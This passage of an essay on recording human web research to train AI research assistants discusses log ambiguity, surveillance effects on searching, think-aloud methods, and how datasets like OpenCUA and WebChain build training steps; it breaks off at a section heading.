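| 10:18:52 | query "probiotics anxiety placebo" |

A searcher spent over four minutes on one page and eight seconds on another, then added a word to her query. This behavior has at least three possible explanations.

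| | Close reading | Confusion | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes on result 2 | She reads every word and notices that the study had no placebo group. | She reads one paragraph four times and still can't tell what the study found. | She reads the headline and goes to put the kettle on. |
| Eight seconds on result 5 | The headline is about the same study. | It looks even more technical. | It is a shop. |
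| Adding "placebo" | She wants a study that compares probiotics with a dummy pill. | She saw the word on both pages and hopes to find out what it means. | The search engine suggests it. |

Joan does something a research assistant should copy in the first story, while in the third she accepts a suggestion from a search box. Imitation training treats the two alike because the recorded situations and actions are identical.

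A more detailed recorder could rule out some of the explanations. If the pointer didn't move for four minutes, Joan was probably in the kitchen. Keystrokes would show whether she typed "placebo" or picked it from a list. But close reading and confusion both involve slow scrolling and going back over the same lines, so even a video of her screen might not distinguish them.

Real logs are just as ambiguous. In 2005 Google hired a testing company to record 401 people searching at home, and the company asked them beforehand what they were looking for. Grimes and colleagues describe one who wanted news of the band Soul Asylum, including any tour dates in Minneapolis. The only query in the log is the band's name, repeated. The person visited the band's websites and a music shop, and the last page listed is a news story about the singer and Hurricane Katrina. The person was dissatisfied because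 most of the pages were out of date, but someone labelling this log might well decide that the searcher had wanted to buy a record, or had found what they wanted in the news story.

Attempts to infer such things automatically had limited success at the time. Grimes and colleagues describe a model that predicted from people's behaviour whether they were satisfied with a search session. Its accuracy reached 74 per cent, against about 56 per cent for a baseline, but only when it also used people's own ratings of individual results. Without those ratings, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent. Today's language models would probably do better, but no model can distinguish the three versions of Joan's morning if their logs are the same.

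The person who did the searching is a better source than an outsider on what the search was for. For *Task Behaviors During Web Search*, Russell, Tang and Kellar labelled 700 sessions by hand and then had 23 people label 252 days of their own sessions. The searchers' own labels were the most accurate. Outsiders found it very difficult to work out what someone was trying to do, or even where one task ended and the next began. Because researchers who work from logs alone often have to make strong assumptions about the tasks behind them, He and Yilmaz asked people to annotate five days of their own logs.

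These annotations are retrospective reports, so they can be wrong too. But they mostly concern what the person was looking for, which people are more likely to remember than why they clicked on result 5. The Google study's method is even less prone to error, since people stated their goal before they started. They were asked again at the end, and their answers had sometimes changed. One person started by looking up thyroid problems and finished pleased to have learned about "hyperthyroid". Another began with Italian nougat, learned that it was called torrone, and then looked for recipes. A developer who had only the final description might mistake something the person learned during the search for something they knew from the start.

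### Two and a half thousand searchers

Small studies can't show how varied searching is. Grimes and colleagues drew 25 random samples of 5,000 queries from 362 million that people in the United States typed into Google over a year. Of the different queries in those samples, 96.5 per cent appeared in only one sample. A developer who records 50 people will therefore collect very few of the things people search for.

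People also differ in how they search. White and Drucker logged the browsing of volunteers who had agreed to it when they downloaded a browser add-on. Over five months in 2005 and 2006, the 2,527 people they analysed viewed about 80 million pages. They divided each person's log into search trails, which begin with a query and continue through the pages the person reaches from it. The average trail lasted just under eight minutes and had about four queries and 18 page views, including returns to earlier pages. Search result pages accounted for less than a third of the activity in these trails.

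To compare trails, White and Drucker turned each one into a string of letters: S for a page of search results, B for any other page, and b for a step back. Joan's first session, in which she opened one review, went back, opened another and then searched for the funding, would be SBbSBS. Someone who opens one result and stops would be SB. The distance between two trails is the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, which is four for these two. For each person, the researchers found the trail with the smallest average distance to that person's other trails, and used that average to measure how much the person's searching varied.

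Most people were fairly consistent. About 17 per cent were so consistent that White and Drucker called them navigators. They dealt with one part of a problem at a time, rarely turned back, and tended to revisit the same websites. About 3 per cent were explorers, who branched off often, typed many queries and visited many new sites. The two groups did not search for noticeably different kinds of things. In the paper's examples, a navigator and an explorer both start with the query "digital cameras" and end up at Amazon. The navigator first compares cameras and reads a review on one other site, while the explorer visits several, including a photography trade association's site.

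Long trails can differ by more letters than short ones, so an explorer may simply be someone whose searches are long and complicated, as White and Drucker acknowledge. They didn't measure whether either group found better information. The percentages describe people who used Internet Explorer two decades ago, so they are no guide to how many navigators there are now.

Because a person's style can persist across subjects, a model trained mostly on logs from a few very active people may pick up their habits rather than those of researchers in general. Developers can easily check for this if each person has an anonymous number in the data.

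Splitting logs into trails can also destroy what a developer most wants to keep. White and Drucker treated each browser window as a separate trail, and ended a trail when the person typed in a web address or checked their email. They accepted that this would cut some trails short in order to remove unrelated pages. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers investigated an unfamiliar site by opening new tabs. Rules like these could make one fact-checker look like two people, one who glanced at a page and gave up, and another who searched for an organisation's name for no apparent reason.

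### Other people's questions

Developers who pay people to demonstrate research usually tell them what to research. This makes the logs easier to compare and the answers easier to check, but people work differently on questions they chose themselves.

*Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* (Russell and Grimes, 2007) compared the same 401 people's searches on assigned and self-chosen tasks. An assigned task might be to find the street address of the Stop N Shop grocery store nearest to a given postcode. For the self-chosen task, participants had to think of something they wanted to find or learn about. They were paid and worked at home over two weeks.

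| Average per session | Own task | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own tasks but typed fewer queries. They repeatedly returned to the same page of results and opened more of the results on it. A developer who treated query count as a sign of effort would therefore tend to favor sessions in which people cared less about the task.

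Russell and Grimes suggest that people were more engaged by their own questions. Someone who has no interest in a question may accept any plausible answer, even if they are well paid. The wording of the assigned tasks probably mattered too. One was to find a man's watch, as a gift, for under 200 dollars, which provides most of the search terms and makes it obvious when to stop. A typical goal that people chose themselves was "find a leather jacket". Someone with that goal has to work out what they want while looking, and may need to see many jackets.

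The comparison was not entirely fair, because people's own tasks were general web searches, while the assigned tasks that the researchers analysed were searches for local businesses, products or images. The type of search made some difference, since average times for the three assigned types ranged from 132 to 178 seconds. People took longer on average over their own tasks than over any of the assigned types, but it is unclear from the study how much of the gap came from choosing the question.

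Assigned tasks are arguably what an AI research assistant needs to learn, since it always works on someone else's question, but a paid demonstrator may not care about the answer as much as a user does. A user who asks for a leather jacket wants a good one, while a demonstrator given the same task may be bored and want to finish. If demonstrators stop at the first plausible answer, imitation training will teach the assistant to stop there too.

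The assigned questions should therefore resemble the ones users ask, including the vague ones. Developers can also let demonstrators pick from a long list, or recruit people who already care about a subject, such as patients' relatives for medical questions. Russell and Grimes recommend mixing some self-chosen tasks with assigned ones. The developer should record which tasks were self-chosen, along with any instructions and pay, because the final question and the clicks alone don't show whether a search was short because the question was easy or because the demonstrator lost interest.

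### Knowing about the recording

Grimes and colleagues say that query logging gives unbiased observations because it doesn't disturb the user. But they also warn that people who agree to install a recorder might behave differently because they know they are being watched. Demonstrators know this too, since a developer who records people properly has to tell them. Logs from people who never think about the recording are therefore a poor guide to how naturally demonstrators will behave.

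White and Drucker tried to keep participants from thinking about the recording by collecting no personal details and never contacting them. This may have helped, but it also meant the researchers could not ask anyone what a search was for.

Some of the best evidence on whether people search differently when they know they may be monitored comes from the Snowden leaks. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. According to the documents, Google's data had been included since 2009. Because many people first learned of the surveillance in June 2013, a change in what they looked up afterwards could show the effect of knowing about it.

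*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) examined how often people in the United States and ten other countries searched Google for 282 terms during 2013. Some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and others were personally embarrassing. For comparison, the researchers added 50 of the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term. Their ratings included how likely the term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

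After the disclosures, searches for the terms most likely to get people in trouble with the government fell by about 10 per cent. The drop in the United States was mainly in these terms, while people in the other countries also searched less for personally sensitive ones.

That figure comes from one version of the research, and another put the fall at 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a blog post about an earlier version, described a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere. It called a headline that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

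The data also have limits. Google publishes each term's popularity relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than the number of times people searched for it. A term's score can therefore fall just because people search more for other things. Some people may also have moved to search engines that promised more privacy, though the best known of these, DuckDuckGo, had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. The most basic problem is that everyone could read the news, so there was no comparison group that the disclosures had not reached.

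### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes actual page views, which avoids the problem with Google's scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, followed monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. The analysis fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

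views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the disclosures) + error

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly trend before June 2013. The numbers of interest are *c*, the sudden jump or drop in June, and *d*, the change in the trend afterwards.

Across all 48 articles, the sudden drop was more than 30 per cent, but the article on Hamas skewed the result. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Without it, the drop was just under 25 per cent, and the trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views each month to a loss of about 26,000.

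Penney compared this with other groups of articles that should not have worried readers.

| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas | just under 25% |
| The 30 terrorism articles that raised most privacy concern | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19%, which could be chance |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, which could be chance |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

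The last row matters most because, if the whole encyclopedia lost 15 per cent of its views at the same time, the disclosures can account for only about ten percentage points of the drop in views of the terrorism articles, as Penney recognises.

The comparison with the security agencies is weaker than it looks. Only one of the drops was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a difference between them, and 26 per cent is not far from 19. In a further analysis, which corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the gap was much clearer, with a drop of 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security articles. The evidence for an effect therefore depends partly on which analysis is used.

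The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have contributed by raising interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the following months look low. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the article figures counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to their phones. Penney's total for the whole encyclopedia covered all platforms. The move to phones might explain part of the long decline after June, but it was gradual and can't easily explain a sharp fall in one month. The comparison groups also showed no similar change in trend.

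Together, the two studies make it likely that some people avoided some subjects, but the effect may have been smaller than the biggest figures, and it may not have lasted. Penney cites a study of Bing searches in which people's behaviour changed immediately after the disclosures but the changes soon faded.

Views of the infrastructure articles hardly changed, which suggests that recording people's research does little to deter them from ordinary subjects. It is more likely to deter them from subjects such as drugs, extremism or mental illness, and this is hard to detect because logs don't show the searches people decided against. A model trained on such logs would therefore have fewer examples of research on these subjects, where users may most need careful help, than on ordinary ones.

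Neither study covers embarrassment about not knowing something. If Joan thinks an expert will read her log, she may not type "what does statistically significant mean". She may carry on without understanding the term, and the developer loses an example of someone noticing and filling a gap in their knowledge.

### Recording employees

The NSA was a distant observer for most people, and few of them probably expected it to take an interest in their reading. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), a later chapter by Marthews and Tucker, maintains that digital surveillance has a meaningful effect, though it describes a common argument that people react less to mass digital surveillance than to being watched in person. According to that argument, a driver may panic at the sight of a parked police car but hardly respond to news of a surveillance programme.

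Employees have reason to act differently when their employer records them, since it knows them by name and decides whether to promote or dismiss them. Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded its own employees' keystrokes, clicks and screens. Employees protested, and Meta allowed partial opt-outs. It later suspended the programme because of a data leak.

Such a programme appeals to developers because employees work on real tasks that matter to them, often for days at a time, so their logs avoid the main weakness of paid demonstrations. The logs also show how people combine searching with spreadsheets, documents and messages, which a browser recorder would miss.

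But recording everything makes people more likely to change what they do. A keystroke recorder keeps the blunt first draft of an email as well as the polite one, and screen images can include a colleague's private message or a medical appointment. Employees who know this might move personal searches to their phones, which would do the training data little harm. But they might also avoid looking up things they think they should already know, or keep a document open to appear busy. The surveillance studies can't show how common this would be, because they counted searches and page views across whole populations rather than following individuals at work.

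Asking employees whether they have changed their behaviour would not be conclusive. In a 2013 survey by PEN, a writers' organisation, 28 per cent of the American writers who responded said they had cut back on or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. But Penney notes that what people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do.

Opt-outs protect employees but affect the data. If the employees who opt out are those with the most sensitive work, the remaining logs will under-represent that work. If employees can switch the recorder off for an hour, the log may show a question followed directly by a finished answer, as though no research had been needed. The recorder should mark when it was off, but not why, so that the developer can leave out tasks with unrecorded steps.

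A leak can also affect later recordings, because employees who may have believed that only a training program would process their keystrokes now have a reason to imagine a colleague reading them. A developer who restarts recording after a leak should therefore label the new logs separately, even if the software and the people are the same.

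## Checking whether the recording changed or misreported the work

Whichever way a collector records research, the finished traces don't show whether the recording changed them. The collector has to plan a comparison before the sessions begin. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Pick some participants at random to do the same tasks silently, with the same logger running.
2. Compare the two groups' accuracy, their times, and which tasks they find hard.
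3. Compare the steps that both groups leave in the log, such as how many pages they open and whether they check one source against another.
4. Compare what people said with a second record, such as their eye movements.
5. Count the discarded recordings and see how they differ from the rest.
6. Test whether people's remarks predict choices they make elsewhere.

Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to talk may already do research differently from people who prefer silence. Both groups know about the logger, so comparing them can show only the effect of speaking, not the effect of being logged. Russo and colleagues also question whether people working silently in a laboratory behave naturally. With nothing at stake, they may take shortcuts, in which case the people thinking aloud could be working more as people do when the answer matters.

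### The Game of 24

Wurgaft and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles from the Game of 24. A player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. With 4, 4, 6 and 8, one solution is (4 + 8) × (6 − 4). Each player had three minutes for each of ten puzzles.

The researchers divided 200 puzzles into 20 sets of similar difficulty. The 640 people who thought aloud were spread across all 20 sets, but the 60 controls worked on only three. The comparison is therefore between the 60 controls and the roughly 96 people who thought aloud on those three sets, before any exclusions.

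| | Thinking aloud | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 49% | 53% | 0.067 |
| Average time | 125.1 seconds | 117.7 seconds | 0.008 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if thinking aloud made no difference. The slowdown is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the drop in accuracy is just short of significant.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared success rates on each puzzle, because gains on some could have cancelled out losses on others. They split the people thinking aloud into random groups of 30 and correlated the groups' success rates across puzzles. The correlation was .83, which is roughly the highest to expect between two groups of that size who worked in the same way. The correlation between people thinking aloud and controls was .79, and the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance (p =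 0.74).

This is some evidence that talking didn't change which puzzles people found hard. But each set ran from very easy to very hard, so almost any two groups would agree on much of the order. The correlation would also stay the same if talking lowered performance equally on every puzzle.

### Four percentage points

It would be wrong to conclude from p = 0.067 that thinking aloud has no effect on accuracy. If the true success rates were 53 and 49 per cent, the number of trials needed in each group would be:

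*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.53 − 0.49)² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, but someone who is good at arithmetic will solve most of their ten puzzles. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's trials are. At 0 they are no more alike than trials from different people, and at 1 they all have the same result. If we assume a value of 0.2, we have to multiply the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. That makes about 6,850 trials, or 685 people, in each group.

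With 60 controls, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of four points. The range of effects consistent with the results, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about eight points to a very slight gain. A collector who had decided in advance that a five-point loss would matter could not rule out a loss that large.

Effects of recording on performance are usually harder to detect in web research. With 50 people per group, each doing one task marked right or wrong, a study can reliably detect a difference between the groups' success rates only if it is about 28 percentage points or more.

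Measuring times, page counts or experts' grades would help, because each carries more information per task than a right-or-wrong score. Wurgaft and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect a 6 per cent slowdown. Giving each person more tasks helps less, because trials from the same person are correlated. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, ten trials from one person give about as much information as 3.6 independent trials, and even a thousand would give no more than five.

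Each person could also do some tasks while thinking aloud and others silently, in random order, so that differences in ability largely cancel out. However, habits from one condition may carry over to the other. Russo and colleagues used this design and trained everyone in all the methods beforehand, and they acknowledged that the training could have influenced the silent sessions too.

### The same answer by a different route

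Equal accuracy in the think-aloud and silent groups would not prove that both worked in the same way, even with thousands of participants. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people chose between products, some of them thinking aloud. The two groups chose much the same products, but later evidence suggested that those who thought aloud had compared the products more by attribute, for example looking at every price, and less one brand at a time.

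Joan might likewise open three reviews when thinking aloud and only one in silence, yet give the same answer.

The collector should therefore compare steps that the log records whether or not people speak. For web research, good measures include the number of different queries, the number of separate sites opened, whether the person looks up who runs an unfamiliar site, and how long they keep searching after first finding the answer. The collector should choose a few in advance, because someone who tests twenty unrelated measures at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "effect" when there is none.

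### Turning speech into a search graph

Speech can show more of the process than clicks can, but someone must convert it into a form that can be compared and counted. Wurgaft and colleagues turned each transcript into a search graph, a diagram in which each point is the set of numbers a player has left and each link is a calculation. The first four remarks in this table are invented, and the last is the researchers' example.

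| Remark | What goes into the graph |
|---|---|
| "Six fours, 24. No, I've still got a four and an eight." | A link from {4, 4, 6, 8} to {4, 8, 24} |
| "Could I get twelve and two?" | A subgoal: a link backwards from {24} to {2, 12} |
| "Four and eight, twelve." | A link from {4, 4, 6, 8} to {4, 6, 12} |
| "Six take away four, two. Times twelve. Yes!" | Links from {4, 6, 12} to {2, 12} and on to {24} |
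| "There has to be some multiplication here." | Nothing |

A language model read each transcript and wrote a short program to draw the graph. Software then checked each graph for wrong sums and for numbers the player didn't have, and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times.

To check the results, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen transcripts. They measured agreement by counting the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's, adjusted for graph size. None of the seven models agreed with the human coders as closely as the two people agreed with each other, but the best three models' scores overlapped a good deal with the human scores. The researchers used the graphs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest errors. Today's models would probably do better.

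The findings depended on which model did the coding. In Claude's graphs, players who set one subgoal solved 65 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 53 per cent for those who set none. Such patterns were weaker or not significant in graphs from the other two leading models. Those models made more errors, so Claude's graphs are more likely to be right. Still, a developer selecting traces with subgoals as good demonstrations should first have a second model code them.

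Errors can also enter earlier, when software turns the recording into text. Ostrovsky, Ungermann and Donkin (2025), in *Using machine learning to automate the collection, transcription, and analysis*, recorded 31 people thinking aloud during a memory test and transcribed them with the speech-recognition program Whisper. Its transcripts had about three errors for every ten words when compared with human transcripts. It often wrote "thank you" when nobody had spoken. Removing the silences first lowered the error rate to 28 per cent. Having a language model correct the text, with a list of the words used in the test, lowered it to 23 per cent.

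Most of the remaining errors were in a few very bad transcripts, and the median transcript had an error rate of only 5 per cent. The collector should listen to a sample of the recordings, especially where the transcript seems out of place. A correction model that favours expected words could also insert something plausible that the person didn't say.

### Comparing speech with a second record

Veridicality is harder to test than reactivity. Researchers can test reactivity by comparing people who think aloud with a group that works silently, but they have no perfect record of a person's thoughts to compare with a transcript. A correct answer is little evidence that a transcript is accurate. Russo and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to misreport the answer itself, so it could be correct even if most of the transcript is inaccurate.

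They suggest two partial substitutes. A researcher can give people similar problems repeatedly and look for remarks they make on some problems but not others. Or the researcher can work out what information a person must have used and check whether the person mentioned it. Both depend heavily on the researcher's interpretation, and the second assumes a theory of how people do the task, which may be what the transcripts are meant to test.

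It is better to have a second record made at the same time, though it can contradict only some kinds of remark.

| What Joan might say | What could contradict it | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "I've read both reviews." | A log showing four seconds on one of them | Whether she understood the other |
| "It says here that a company paid." | The text of the page, or eye movements that never reached that line | Whether she cared |
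| "I chose it because it's a task force." | Eye movements that never reached those words | Whether that was the reason |

*Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (Benz, Taha and Vorholzer, 2026) combined recorded speech with eye tracking. Twenty physics students looked at graphs of the force on an object and its position as a motor pulled it across a rough surface, and had to decide whether it was sliding, sticking or doing both. Each student studied one graph while thinking aloud and another silently, and a camera tracked their eyes both times.

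The researchers found no significant difference in where students looked when they were speaking. They warn that the sample was too small to show that the two conditions were equivalent.

On average, 60 per cent of the students' fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) were on the force data, but only about 42 per cent of their remarks concerned force. In the explanations they wrote afterwards, the share was 38 per cent. Benz and colleagues interpret this to mean that people select from what they see when they speak, and select again when they write. Alternatively, force may have been harder to read from the graph and needed more looking. Eye movements can mislead too, since a student can look straight at a rising line and think it means the object is standing still.

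A mismatch between speech and gaze is a reason to look more closely at a trace, but it doesn't prove that the speaker was wrong. The collector can be more confident that a remark is wrong when it conflicts with the log, such as when someone claims to have read a page they never opened.

### Counting what was thrown away

Wurgaft and colleagues kept 4,947 of the 6,400 trials from people asked to think aloud.

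| Reason for leaving trials out | Trials |
|---|---|
| No speech relevant to the puzzle | 1,240 |
| Remaining trials of people who had already lost at least half | 174 |
| One puzzle repeated a practice problem | 22 |
| Corrupted audio | 17 |

That is a loss of 23 per cent, and 99 of the 640 people were missing from the data entirely. This happened even though software checked for speech every 20 seconds and prompted quiet players to speak more, and players rated after each puzzle how fully they had voiced their thoughts.

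The discarded trials are unlikely to be a random sample. If people went quiet when a puzzle got difficult, discarding those trials removes some of the hardest thinking. It also makes the comparison with the silent group less fair, because that group keeps its difficult trials. The collector should compare the groups twice, once with everyone and once with only the people whose recordings are usable. Accuracy, times and clicks are still available for the discarded trials and show what kind of work is missing.

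A low discard rate may just reflect a lenient rule. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes how 240 people thought aloud while working on written problems, such as diagnosing a fault. The researchers dropped only 19 of 1,365 transcripts, 13 for having three words or fewer and six for not being in English. That rule would keep a transcript consisting only of "I have no idea". The number of discards is hard to interpret unless the collector also publishes the rule.

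Recordings that the collector keeps can also be missing some thoughts. In *Exploring Human-Like Thinking in Search Simulations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to search the web and say what they were thinking before each action. The researchers did not remind them to do so, to avoid disturbing them.

| Action | Recorded | With a spoken thought |
|---|---|---|
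| Query | 732 | 690 (94%) |
| Click on a result | 1,425 | 1,063 (75%) |
| Decision to stop | 296 | 296 (100%) |

People said nothing before a quarter of their clicks, perhaps because they recognised a promising result too quickly to have anything to report. A developer who kept only the clicks with a thought attached would lose many of these quick choices, and the remaining traces would make clicking look more deliberate than it was.

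### Predicting other choices

If what people say reflects how they think, their words should help predict what they do. In *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025), Hanbo Xie, Huadong Xiong and Robert Wilson tested this on 44,038 choices between gambles, each paired with a transcript of the person thinking aloud. Language models given the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models or neural networks did.

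Such a result shows that the transcripts contain information about the choices, but not that the reasons given in them are true. If someone says "I'll take the safe one" and then takes it, their choice is easy to predict whatever their reason was.

In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose between pairs of lotteries, such as a 0.1 per cent chance of €6,000 or a 0.2 per cent chance of €3,000, and then write how and why they had chosen. A language model checked each explanation for 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better worst outcome. Each reason favours one lottery or the other, and the reasons the model found favoured the chosen lottery 95 per cent of the time.

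People wrote their explanations after choosing, so an invented reason would fit the choice as well as the real one. In a harder test, the researchers hid a fifth of the choices and predicted them from the explanations of the others.

| Basis for the prediction | Hidden choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Everyone's reasons, over all the problems | 65.1% |
| The same person's reasons on other problems | 65.1% |
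| Other people's reasons on the same problem | 76.3% |
| Prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, fitted to the data | 73.1% |

Knowing the reasons a person had given elsewhere was no more useful than knowing the average person's reasons. Fuławka and colleagues conclude that people use different reasons for different problems. Another possible explanation is that each problem suggests a plausible reason, which people give whether or not they used it, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

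The researchers also tested whether people's written explanations added anything to their choices. For comparison, they made predictions from every reason consistent with what people had chosen, ignoring what they wrote. Predictions from the written reasons were better by 0 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on how the researchers grouped the reasons. The gain was small, but the explanations also greatly reduced the number of possible reasons.

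Speech recorded during a choice may help more. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model write small programs to imitate each of 72 people choosing between gambles. The model worked from the person's choices, either with or without what they had said. The programs then predicted ten other choices by the same person. Adding speech improved the score for 60 per cent of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

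It also changed the kind of program that did best for 69 per cent of people. One kind might compare two gambles directly, while another might first work out an overall value for each. Different programs can produce the same choices, so choices alone often can't show which program is right. But the language model might also produce a different kind of program if it ran again on the same data, so speech may not have caused all of these changes. The ten choices were not a completely fresh test either, because the system used its scores on them to decide which programs to improve.

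Another approach is to tell people how to decide and see whether the transcripts show it. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* did this with choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Language models could detect from the transcripts when instructions had changed people's strategies. This shows the method can pick up a known difference, although people may talk more about a strategy they have just been told to use than about one of their own.

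People can also write their strategy as a rule that a computer can follow. In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* (2008), people repeatedly chose one of four mobile phones and then wrote rules for how they had chosen. Their rules predicted 73 per cent of the observed choices in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Guessing would have predicted 25 per cent.

A collector could adapt these tests to web research by having a model predict which results Joan opens in her next session. The model would make the prediction three times, using her earlier clicks alone, those clicks with her own remarks, and those clicks with someone else's remarks on the same tasks. If her own remarks help no more than the other person's, they probably reveal little about how she in particular chooses. If they help more, they still may not reflect the reasons she started with, because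 saying aloud that she prefers task forces may lead her to start choosing them.

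## Turning recordings into training examples

A full recording of Joan's ten minutes would contain a video of her screen and thousands of pointer positions, key presses and scrolls. That is far too much detail for a model to copy. Before training, a developer has to decide what counts as one action, which screenshot goes with it, what to do about her mistakes, and whether to add thoughts she never spoke.

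Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took all of these steps and published their method in *OPENCUA*. They were building computer-use agents, models that look at screenshots and operate a computer by clicking and typing. Nearly half of their recordings involve web applications, and the rest cover work such as spreadsheets and photo editing.

The program used to record the AgentNet dataset ran in the background on people's own computers. Over six months, students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies used it to record themselves doing tasks. The released dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, and cost about $32,000 to build.

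People chose their own tasks, drawing on a list of about 200 popular programs and websites. Each task was supposed to take more than 15 steps, and reviewers rejected any with fewer than five. Wang and colleagues wanted harder tasks than those in most earlier datasets, which averaged between five and twelve steps.

The rule also favours methods that take more steps. Reopening a closed browser tab, for example, takes one keyboard shortcut or several clicks through the history menu, and someone who has to reach 16 steps has no reason to use the shortcut. Training data collected under such a rule would include few questions that a good researcher can answer with one search, and so would give a research assistant few examples of stopping early. Choosing questions by difficulty would avoid this.

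### From events to steps

Simple rules merge the raw events into steps. They would handle Joan's search for the funding roughly as follows. The pointer and wheel counts are invented.

| Raw recording | Step in the training data |
|---|---|
| 180 pointer positions, button down, button up | click on the search box |
| 38 key presses | write "probiotic depression trials who funded" |
| Enter key down, Enter key up | press Enter |
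| 14 turns of the mouse wheel | scroll down |

The steps keep the order of Joan's actions but not the time between them. A page she studied for four minutes and one she left after eight seconds both become a click followed by "back". The model doesn't need to copy her reading speed, but the developer should keep the times in a separate file because they help show which pages she might have read.

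Each step also needs a picture of the screen before the person acted. In the video frame at the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the button. A model trained on such frames could do well by finding the pointer and clicking there, which would be useless once it had to decide for itself where to click. Wang and colleagues' software therefore goes back to the start of the pointer's movement, then further back to the last frame that looks different from that one.

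Tencent's Hy Frontier Team dealt with the same problem while preparing human recordings for *UI-Mate* (2026), a more recent computer-use agent. Buttons often change colour when the pointer rests on them, which also reveals the answer. The team replaces an affected frame with an earlier one, or with a later one if the page had not finished loading, and then checks the example again. The second check matters because an earlier frame may not show what was clicked. If Joan's pointer was already moving when result 6 appeared, a frame from before the movement would not include that result.

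The wording of the task can also leak answers. In OpenCUA, a model rewrites people's vague goals as more precise ones. For the search about Italian nougat in Google's study, for example, a rewritten goal that mentioned "torrone" would give the agent a word the person had to discover. The agent would also get less practice with the vague questions users ask.

### Mistakes worth keeping

Earlier projects required error-free demonstrations. Wang and colleagues accepted errors because an agent also has to learn how to recover from them. A model they call the reflector compares the screen before and after each step and generates explanations for steps that were wrong or redundant. The researchers skip these steps in training but keep the ones that follow, so the agent can learn how the person got back on track without learning to make the mistake.

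This works well for a click in the wrong place, because the result is visible, but mistakes in research often leave the screen looking normal. Joan's coin-toss remark changed nothing on her screen, and her next click looked sensible. A reflector might also call a search redundant because it found nothing, although unsuccessful searches are one reason to record people instead of collecting their finished reports. Somebody who knows the subject should therefore review a sample of the steps the reflector removes.

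### Writing the missing thoughts

At this point each example has a screen and an action but no reasoning. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to write the reasoning. The model received the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the recorded action, with a red marker where the person had clicked and an enlarged view of that spot. It wrote a thought to precede the action, covering what had just changed, what to do next and what should happen as a result. This cost about 60 cents per task, or three cents a step.

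For Joan's click on result 6, Claude would probably write something about task forces and the trials they review, and a reader couldn't tell from it that she had seen a leaflet.

*UI-Mate* uses a similar method. A teacher model adds the reasoning and a description for each action, but may not change the action. The teacher works from the same instructions and history that the agent will have. Automatic checks then reject reasoning that doesn't match the action or that reveals information the agent would not have.

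Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 31,725 recordings on 428 websites for *WebChain*. A language model wrote the tasks from a list of each site's functions, so that no task involved, for example, sorting by user reviews on a site without that option. People completed each task in about a minute. Another model then wrote a rationale that "thinks aloud". Fan and colleagues say this exposes the thinking behind each action, but it can't, because the model had only a record of what people did, not what they thought.

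For many of these tasks the difference hardly matters. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the goal is to find a $300 television. According to the rationale, the brand filter is already on and the price filter comes next. The person probably had much the same thought, since the task left little else to think about. But in open-ended research, a click can have many possible reasons, so a rationale written afterwards is more likely to miss the real one.

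### How much the thoughts helped

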